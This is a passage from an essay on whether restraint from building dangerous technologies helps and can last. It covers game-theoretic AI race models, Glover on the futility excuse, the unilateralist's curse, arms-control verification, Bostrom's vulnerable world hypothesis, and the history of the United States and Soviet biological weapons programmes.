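All three cases therefore fail as examples of restraint. Teller's bomb and perhaps the aircraft still count against the literal claim that someone will build everything feasible, but only a case that meets all four conditions can refute the amended claim about technologies worth building. Even if nine in ten of Maas's candidates failed in the same way, 16 would be left.

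The test is strict, and it may reject some cases unfairly. People sometimes develop a substitute because they are worried about harm, and officials who drop a project on principle may find it easier to tell their colleagues that it cost too much. These errors make restraint look rarer than it is, as does the forgetting that Maas describes. Other errors make it look more common. Researchers looking for restraint will tend to find it, and a secret programme can hide a broken promise. Any list of unbuilt technologies also includes some that people will build later, as a list drawn up in 1950 would have included the electric car, which was later revived. Nobody knows which errors are larger, so the number of known cases is weak evidence of how common restraint has been.

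The claim about broad capabilities is the best supported of the three, though as a tendency and not a law. If research continues, people will probably obtain most capabilities whose value many of them can see in advance, but the evidence leaves the timing uncertain by decades and the uses even more uncertain. The claim about competition holds where a technology gives its owners a decisive advantage and their rivals are close enough to fear it. Restraint is hardest when both conditions apply, because each party must then consider what its own refusal would achieve if a rival went ahead.

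## Does it help if only one party refrains?

In 1949 the atomic energy commissioner Gordon Dean opposed publicly renouncing the hydrogen bomb because the Soviet Union might build it anyway. Governments and AI companies now reason about each other in much the same way. They argue that if they do not build the technology, someone less careful will, so by refraining they would lose the benefits and protect nobody.

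The people most worried about a danger are the most likely to hold back, which leaves the work to those who worry least. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries in 2020 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person. Several of the programmes were run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. When many parties can each go ahead alone, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

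The objection to refraining alone is that a rival will build the technology anyway, just as soon, and with worse results. Any of these three claims can be false. The rival may want the technology only because it expects others to have it. It may want the technology badly but need the leader's research to build it. Or it may be just as careful as the leader, since an accident would hurt it too.

Even if the rival is careless, joining the race can make everyone less careful. Suppose that only the first finished system matters, and that a careful developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful developer drops out, the risk is 30%. If it stays in and has an even chance of finishing first, the risk falls to 20%, and the objection is right. But if competition leads both developers to skip tests, adding ten percentage points to each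 one's risk, the overall risk is 30%, the same as if the careful developer had dropped out, and the disaster may come sooner.

### A game with two countries

In a simple game, whether it helps to refrain alone depends on the size of the possible disaster. Two countries, A and B, can each build a technology or refrain. If both refrain, each gets 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both build, each gets 2. Each builder also adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster in which both countries lose L. If both build, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%.

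| A's choice | B's choice | A's expected payoff | If L = 5 | If L = 15 | If L = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrain | Refrain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Build | Refrain | 4 − 0.1L | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Refrain | Build | −0.1L | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3 |
| Build | Build | 2 − 0.19L | 1.05 | −0.85 | −3.7 |

If B refrains, A does better by building when 4 − 0.1L > 3, or when L is below 10. If B builds, A does better by building when 2 − 0.19L > −0.1L, or when L is below about 22.

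When L is below 10, building is therefore each country's best choice whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both refrained. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When L is between 10 and about 22, each country prefers to do what the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but will chase a hare if they doubt that the others will stay at their posts. When L is above about 22, refraining is best whatever the other country does. A country that builds after its rival has built gains 2 by keeping up, but it also raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 19%, and the expected loss from that extra risk is greater than 2.

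Two people who disagree about unilateral restraint may therefore disagree only about L. In a stag hunt, they may also disagree about whether the rival will refrain. If L is 12, a country should refrain only if it thinks there is at least an 82% chance that its rival will too. This threshold falls to 57% if L is 15 and to 17% if L is 20.

The countries may also estimate L differently. If A puts it at 30 and B at 5, B will build and A will refrain, and A will still think it was right to refrain. A would gain most by changing B's mind about the danger. If B came to believe that L was 15, it would prefer to refrain as long as it was confident that A would too.

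Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same pattern in a more realistic model, where two firms can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and once the leading firm's capabilities move ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the only equilibrium (where neither firm gains by changing course alone) is for both to race. When the risk is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and when it is high, keeping pace is the only equilibrium. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint.

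Both models include only the parties' own losses. A disaster that caused each firm a loss of 5 might cause everyone else a loss of 5,000, and the firms would still race. The models also assume that the parties are equally careful, so neither applies to someone whose specific fear is a reckless rival.

### How races affect safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examined how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In their model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

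A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. At e = 0 they do not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, x, raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only makes its own AI more dangerous. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

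s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking fewer precautions.

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
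| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge about capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when they need to gamble. A team that knows it is weak realizes it can win only by skipping precautions. If everyone's capability is public, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

Adding teams makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 10, the risk of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

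The model gives some support to refraining alone. If one of five equally ignorant teams drops out, the risk in the first row falls from 60% to 50%, even though somebody still builds the AI. Reducing enmity helps more, since the risk would fall to 20% if the five teams minded losing half as much. But the model assumes that all the teams have the same preferences, so it does not show what happens if the most conscientious team leaves.

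Later work supports the concern about the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had human participants play a simplified AI race and found that falling behind led them to develop less safely. If real developers behave in the same way, a careful leader that sprints ahead may make its rivals more reckless.

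The models give different results on whether rivals should know each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy usually reduces the risk, whereas Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. This is because each team in Armstrong's model chooses its safety level once, so it can use what it knows about rivals only to compete. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other over time and can respond if one speeds up. The longer a firm can hide its work, the larger the lead it can build before the other reacts. Secrecy may therefore help rivals who are going to race anyway, but it harms those trying to hold back together.

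### Glover on making no difference

Individuals also use "If I don't do it, someone else will" as an excuse. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that another scientist would otherwise take the job. Glover noted that a hired killer could use the same defence, but he still took it seriously because he thought the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

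An act can make a small difference even when people say it makes none. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody would notice one missing bean, but the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. An engineer who writes one small part of a dangerous system is in a similar position.

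The weapons scientist has a better excuse than the bandits, because if the scientist refused, a replacement would do all of the harm. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this reply fails. If the question describes the situation fully, including the replacement waiting to step in, the answer is the same as for one scientist. If it leaves out how others will react, acting on the answer can be disastrous. For example, a state might disarm because it would be good if every state disarmed, and then be destroyed.

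Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do useful work instead, which the person who takes the job might not have done. A refusal on principle may also lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues. Someone who takes the job and campaigns against such work will look like a hypocrite, and someone who takes it intending to work slowly will have to deceive people every day.

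Side effects can also build on themselves in what Glover called spirals. When some people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell too. Similarly, each refusal might make the next one slightly easier, but nobody can tell in advance how many refusals it takes to start a spiral. Glover accepted that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have good reason to take the job.

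Glover was less sympathetic to people who refuse just to keep their own hands clean. He called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Bernard Williams had described a traveller who can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one of them himself. Glover thought that people could admire a traveller who was unable to shoot and still believe that he had chosen wrongly, because 19 more people would die.

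Fairness gives a different reason to refrain. Glover accepted that it is unfair to stop helping to push a car, because the others must then push harder. He saw no unfairness in failing to vote, because that doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, points out that some people think unfairness is wrong even when it burdens nobody. A lone builder is unfair on either view, because it profits from others' restraint while exposing them to the risk.

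By Glover's standard, the futility objection succeeds in some cases. Building a technology is not wrong if a rival will build exactly the same thing equally soon and refusing has no other effects. He doubted that refusing lacks other effects as often as people claim.

### What a party can achieve alone

A leader that stops can also slow its rivals, because they often learn from it. A working device proves that the idea is sound, and published research helps others copy it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists withholding research among the ways to slow dangerous AI. It mentions a precedent from the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others arranged to hold back nuclear results that might have helped Germany. Restraint works less well against a rival that has spies or enough talent to make the discoveries itself.

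A leader can also give everyone more time to prepare. Suppose it would finish in two years and its nearest rival in three. If it pauses for six months, everyone gains six months and it still finishes first. If it stops for good, everyone gains a year, plus any delay to a rival that was copying it, but the rival finishes first. A leader can therefore pause for up to the length of its lead and still finish first.

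Self-interest alone can lead a firm to pause. In the version of Fudenberg and Koh's model where firms hold back, a firm that is ahead races to a certain distance beyond safety research and then stops, while the follower keeps going at full speed. The leader resumes once either safety research or the follower has caught up. The pause reduces the risk but does not end it, because what the leader has already built remains dangerous in the meantime. Grace thinks people undervalue delays like this because they tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

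A party can also make its restraint conditional, as Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949 and as some AI laboratories have done in their pledges. Suppose A promises to refrain as long as B does, and B believes A would start building as soon as B did. B can no longer hope to be the only builder, so it must choose between both refraining, which is worth 3, and both building, which is worth less than 2. It will refrain even when L is small. The offer fails if B could build in secret and get far ahead before A found out.

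Sometimes an unconditional refusal comes before a wider agreement. According to *Science without conscience is the death of the soul* in the New York Review of Books, the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and an international convention followed in 1972, although Britain had already proposed a treaty.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that people who favour racing describe a prisoner's dilemma. But they argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that speeds up for fear of a rival may create the competition it feared.

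Some technology races may be partly imaginary. Grace argued that if a machine would probably destroy its makers, it is as useless to them as one that nobody wants. People might still build it by mistake, but no economic force would push them to. In the two-country game, this is the case where L is above 22. She also pointed out that countries barely pursue genetic engineering of humans, even though it might make them more competitive and no explicit agreement between them forbids it.

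Her argument depends on developers sharing her view of the danger, and she conceded that they might be "very committed to being wrong". They can also be wrong about their rivals. In 1960 many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it had only a handful.

### Making restraint believable

A rival will respond to restraint only if it believes the restraint is real. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. The aim is to make a frightened adversary less likely to attack first. The paper discusses promises about how such systems would be used, and leaves aside promises not to build them.

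Such promises are hard to believe for two reasons. Penalties that matter to a government today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because new leaders take office and power may corrupt the current ones.

A public pledge puts a government's reputation at stake, and a law giving Congress more say over first strikes would make breaking the pledge more politically damaging. But Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, or that a dominant state would care much about foreign opinion. In their basic model, an aggressive state keeps its promise only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination.

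Spending money up front does not make a state's restraint more convincing, because a state that plans to dominate its rivals has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to pay to appear restrained.

A more promising approach is for the state to put up a deposit that it would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacked. But the deposit would have to be enormous, and a state with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. Other proposals would make aggression technically difficult, using weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, or AI systems that refuse to help start one. However, developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a restricted system might help its owners build an unrestricted successor.

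Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is very difficult if an adversary is certain that the United States will gain decisive power and that it wants to use that power. Real adversaries are less certain. They may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that its leaders would use it to destroy them. Several weak measures together might then be enough to keep an adversary from attacking.

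A promise not to build the technology would be easier to make believable in one respect, because a state that kept it would never acquire the overwhelming power that might tempt it to break its word. But the state would have to prove that it had no secret programme. Patell and Guest note that ruling out hidden AI systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States, which few governments would welcome.

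### When the objection holds

The objection that refusing alone is futile holds when a rival is close behind, needs no help, and will go ahead whatever anyone else does. It also requires that the refusal have no useful influence on others and that one more builder add little danger. A junior weapons scientist whose job ten others want is often in this position, but a leading company or a great power seldom is, because its rivals watch and copy it, and a long lead gives it time to pause.

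The objection is also strong when a rival is much more careless and a careful party could beat it without dropping precautions. This is the best argument for a safety-minded developer to stay in a race. But if the developer keeps dropping precautions to stay ahead, it loses the difference in care that justified taking part.

Claims about rivals are often hard to check, and people who want to build have a reason to exaggerate them. A developer who cites a rival as a reason to build should be able to say what evidence about that rival would persuade the developer to stop.

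Even where the objection holds, it shows only that refraining alone is a mistake. In a prisoner's dilemma, both parties would be better off if both refrained than if neither did, so they have a reason to make an agreement. Each also has a reason to break it, because each does better by building, whatever the other does.

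## Can an agreement to refrain last?

Some critics accept that rivals could agree to leave a technology alone, but expect the agreement to break down sooner or later. People cannot unlearn how to build something, and building it usually gets cheaper, so more of them can afford to. A new government may not want to keep an agreement its predecessor signed. If a single device could do the damage the agreement was meant to prevent, one defector could cause that damage even if everyone else complied.

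Bostrom wrote in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent." He also pointed out that reluctant states can delay an agreement for decades, and that an earlier supporter may have changed its mind by the time the last of them is ready to join.

Even a small yearly risk becomes serious over a long period. If an agreement has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is about 36% (0.98^50).

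| Yearly chance of breakdown | Still in force after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

The table uses the same risk for every year. In practice, falling costs raise the yearly risk, while habit and well-run institutions may lower it. Nobody knows the rate in advance. Suppose an agreement is equally likely to be solid, with no chance of breaking down, or weak, with a 4% chance each year. The average risk at the start is still 2%, but the chance of lasting 50 years rises to about 56%. If it does last that long, the chance that it was solid is nearly 90%. A long record is therefore some evidence that restraint will continue, unless the technology has become much easier to build in the meantime.

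### The unilateralist's curse

The number of parties matters as much as the number of years. If each of 10 laboratories has a 5% chance of building a forbidden device, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With 20 laboratories, it is about 64%.

None of the laboratories has to be selfish for this to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of agents who each want to go ahead with a project only if it would benefit everyone. None of them knows its true value, so each makes an estimate that is somewhat wrong. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N agents goes ahead is

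1 − (1 − p)^N

If the project's harm equals the typical error in the agents' estimates (one standard deviation), each agent has about a 16% chance of thinking it good. With only four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. The average of their estimates may be quite accurate, but the most optimistic agent decides what happens. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

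In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, did so in 1859 because he wanted something to hunt, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse can also prevent an agreement from starting. If a treaty takes effect only once every state has ratified it, the state that thinks worst of it can block it for all the others.

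Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the bias toward acting. They can share what they know, though this doesn't help if the information itself is dangerous, and people often still disagree afterwards. Each can also ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, a lone agent would act on any estimate above zero, but each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1. People can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, a custom or a majority vote.

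National laws only move the problem to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to permit it. Votes require a decision about who can take part. If only those able to build the technology can vote, anyone who thought it too dangerous to develop the ability has no say. All of these remedies also depend on goodwill, so they will not restrain a terrorist and may not restrain a company that expects large profits.

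Another reason for doubt is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an online forum, emphasizes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this point. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) answered that the successes of science may amount to one lucky bet rather than many separate ones. They also admitted that a habit of conformity could help groups that are already too powerful, such as a cartel of mafia bosses. Ellsberg's example is a good reason to tolerate lone action when a mistake would do limited harm, but a poor guide to decisions such as whether to release a pathogen.

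The 40% figure assumes that the laboratories decide independently. If all ten would make the same choice, because they obey one law or trust the same evidence, the chance that any of them builds the device falls to 5%, but if one builds it, all ten will. Once one laboratory has gone ahead, the others may also see little point in holding back. When decisions are linked in these ways, assuming independence tends to overstate the chance of a first breach and understate how quickly the rest will follow.

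### How verification works

Parties that would abandon an agreement if others cheated need a way to know that the others are keeping to it. Verification usually involves five steps:

1. Declare. Each party lists its relevant sites, materials and equipment, so that inspectors have something to check.
2. Find a bottleneck. The parties choose to monitor something that forbidden work requires and that is hard to hide.
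3. Inspect. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find on visits, in records and through sensors, and search for sites that nobody declared.
4. Detect in time. They have to discover cheating before the cheat has finished.
5. Respond. The other parties then have to make the cheat stop, or protect themselves.

Even careful inspection is useless if it exposes a violation too late for the other parties to respond. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months, inspectors visit every three months, and each visit has a 40% chance of exposing it. If the other parties need six months to respond, only the visits in months three and six come early enough. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If better equipment cuts the project to eight months, no visit comes early enough, even though the inspectors are as skilled as before. Technical progress can therefore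 make an agreement ineffective before anyone breaks it.

Building nuclear weapons involves an unusually good bottleneck for inspectors to monitor. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs to build one, including physicists, chemists, computing power, money, processing plants and enriched uranium or plutonium. Most countries have physicists and computers, but few have enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the few places that produce or store them. Specialised chips might be a similar bottleneck for AI.

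Permitted and forbidden work can look alike, a problem known as dual use, and this can swamp inspectors with false alarms. Suppose one of 1,000 biology laboratories is secretly making a weapon, and inspectors flag 90% of guilty laboratories but also 5% of innocent ones. They would expect about 50 false alarms and at most one real one. Governments would soon tire of investigating, and a cheat could pass off a real alarm as another mistake. The 1972 biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a large scale.

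It is even harder to verify that a state has given up knowledge. Inspectors can watch a state demolish a factory, but the state cannot prove that it kept no copy of a file. If a technology needs only knowledge, as Joy expected some would, there might be no bottleneck to monitor.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided drawing one through luck rather than care.

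To show what a black ball might look like, he imagined that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. If governments banned nuclear physics, the students and professors forced out of the field would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden them first. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, many cities would be lost.

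The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

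Bostrom does not think relinquishment can solve the general problem, because halting all invention would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. People can still avoid particularly dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could let a country make bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. Reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would help less than it seems, because with some technologies one such person would be enough. He guesses that halving their number might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%.

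This leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers intervene if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He estimates that watching everybody would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because they might have only days or hours to act after a dangerous discovery. This surveillance is meant for technologies that individuals could use. For weapons that only states can build, the remedy would be a world authority able to inspect and overrule states.

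One objection is that such power would itself be a catastrophic risk. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. If nobody could plot against it, the tyranny might be permanent. The people running the system could also build the forbidden weapons themselves, since nobody would be watching them.

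Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will draw a black ball this century and that total surveillance would prevent the disaster. If permanent tyranny would be just as bad, surveillance is worth having only if the chance of it leading to such tyranny is below 10%. Nobody can estimate either figure well, but the danger of tyranny would begin as soon as the system existed, whereas the black ball might never come. Bostrom suggests building the system and leaving it mostly switched off, but he accepts that even this could make oppression more likely. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

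His argument is more persuasive as a reason to act early. Ordinary inspection may be enough to control a dangerous technology while it still depends on a few factories or specialists, but once anyone can use it, the only remaining protection may be a police state.

### Forgetting how to build a bomb

People can lose the skill needed to build a technology, even if they cannot unlearn the facts behind it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that bomb designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which, like the ability to ride a bicycle, cannot be fully written down and has to be learned from practice or from other people. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted to build them again would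 need more than written instructions.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes what happened when other countries tried to copy the first American design. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb, with a sketch and measurements. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and were only trying to reproduce the bomb, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. By 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, who insisted that their computer programs could not replace human judgement.

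The Soviet delay is only partial evidence for tacit knowledge, because producing plutonium in a country devastated by war also took enormous effort. Four years is also short compared with how long a ban would have to last. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might build a crude bomb fairly quickly, and Bostrom expects that even forgotten nuclear knowledge would return once physicists resumed their research.

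But the loss of skills doesn't need to be permanent to be useful. In the inspection example above, suppose lost skills lengthen the secret project from 12 months to 24. Six visits now come early enough, and the chance of catching the cheat in time rises from 64% to 95%.

Tacit knowledge offers less protection where a file contains most of what a user needs. Someone who copies a trained AI model doesn't have to know how its developers trained it. Biology seems to lie in between, since a lack of practical laboratory skill still held back the novices in the 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues.

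### What holds restraint in place

Disarmament is harder to reverse when a country dismantles more than its weapons. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons programme as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, all of which have to be undone. Restraint in other fields also tends to depend on several factors.

A law can punish cheats and give inspectors the right to enter a building, but a later government can repeal it, and many arms treaties allow members to withdraw after giving notice. A taboo can work even where inspectors cannot go, because officials may be ashamed to propose something that everyone around them considers monstrous. But the taboo may weaken if somebody breaks it and goes unpunished.

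Professional norms influence who gets funding, jobs and publication. Early this century, for example, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. Norms do less to restrain someone willing to work in secret, as the Chinese scientist He Jiankui did before he announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018.

The loss of skills keeps working even if leaders change their minds, though only until a new programme has trained enough people. Substitutes also outlast changes of government. Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* points out that people abandon useless or outdated technology without having to forget it. The physicist Freeman Dyson and others spent years on Project Orion, a rocket that nuclear explosions would have propelled, and nobody needs a treaty to stop people from building it now. A country with a good substitute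 gives up little by refraining, so some of the most durable refusals may be ones that were a sacrifice at first but no longer are.

Having several supports makes an agreement safer than having one only if they do not all fail at once. If a law and a taboo each have a 10% chance of failing in a given decade, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. But the failures may not be independent, because a major war could destroy both the law and the taboo within a week.

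### What a temporary halt is worth

The instability objection is strongest against restraint that has to last forever. If a defence will be ready in 15 years, a ban with a 2% yearly chance of breaking down has about a 74% chance of lasting long enough. Even a ban that fails after ten years gives the people working on the defence time they might not otherwise have had. But Bostrom points out that delay cannot solve the problem if attacking remains easier than defending however far technology advances.

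Delay can also make the eventual jump larger. Suppose a moratorium forbids building a complete system, but the parts for it keep doubling in power every year. After five years, the first builder could use parts 32 times as powerful. Without the moratorium, people would have used several weaker versions and might have found some of the faults while the damage was still small. If the moratorium also slowed work on the parts, so that they doubled only every two and a half years, the jump would be fourfold.

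A halt may also let weaker competitors catch up. If the leaders stop at an agreed limit and others continue until they reach it, more parties will be ready to race when the halt ends, and none will have a comfortable lead. The leaders would then be less able to pause again if they discovered a problem.

Temporary restraint is most useful when it covers the parts as well as the finished product, and when researchers can build defences without the finished product to study. A moratorium with a fixed end date may expire before anyone has built those defences. If the moratorium instead ends when a defence works, everyone who wants to resume has a reason to help build one. They also have a reason to declare it ready too soon, so someone else should test it.

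## The record in weapons

For more than a century, governments have promised not to build particular weapons, and we now know what some of them were doing in secret. This record is therefore a good way to check the claims about rivals, cheating and collapse.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, without waiting for any other country to do the same. The army had been developing them since the Second World War and had a stockpile. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft sprayed germs that infected monkeys on boats many miles downwind, so officials had good reason to think the weapons would work.

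According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a review of the chemical and biological programmes in April 1969, partly because he expected public criticism of them. Officials conducted the review from late May until 10 November, and Nixon made his decision about two weeks later. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he complained that nobody had carried out such a review for over 15 years and that the programmes "lacked definition and direction".

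The main reasons for stopping were military. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can blow them back over friendly troops, and nobody could predict where an epidemic would end. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying in private that if anyone used germs on the country, "we'll nuke 'em". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, an argument Joy later repeated. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to produce the weapons, but Nixon overruled them.

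Nixon gave up less than it may seem when he renounced biological weapons. He kept chemical weapons and allowed research on defences against biological attack. The decision also fails one part of the test for a real case of restraint, because nuclear weapons were a better substitute.

The renunciation has held for 57 years, with some limited lapses. The army had destroyed its stocks by 1973, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin until Senate investigators learned of it in 1975. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender worked at the army's biodefense laboratory, although a panel of scientists later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this.

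The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention did not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed at once and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its deputy head before he emigrated in 1992, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the programme at its peak.

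In April 1979, a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but outside experts could not settle the matter for 13 years, and Meselson found the meat story plausible for a time. In 1992 he led a team to the city that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

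Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had continued, and ordered it to stop. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in December 1991. A public promise that nobody could check had done little to reassure the people working on the other side.

Joy called the American decision "a shining example of relinquishment" and wrote that the 1972 convention embodied it, but he did not mention the Soviet violation. The omission weakens his argument for treaties more than his argument for unilateral restraint. The United States gave up a working weapon and did not return to it even after learning that its main rival had cheated. But the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme for nearly 20 years under a treaty it had signed, which is a strong example for anyone who expects agreed restraint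 to break down.

The record only partly supports the objection that one party's restraint changes nothing. American restraint did not stop the Soviet programme. The United States also gave up little, since its nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country without nuclear weapons would have had much more to fear from a rival that cheated.

The Biological Weapons Convention has almost 190 members but still has no inspectors. Diplomats spent six years drafting an inspection agreement, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive programmes, which both deny.

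### The hydrogen bomb

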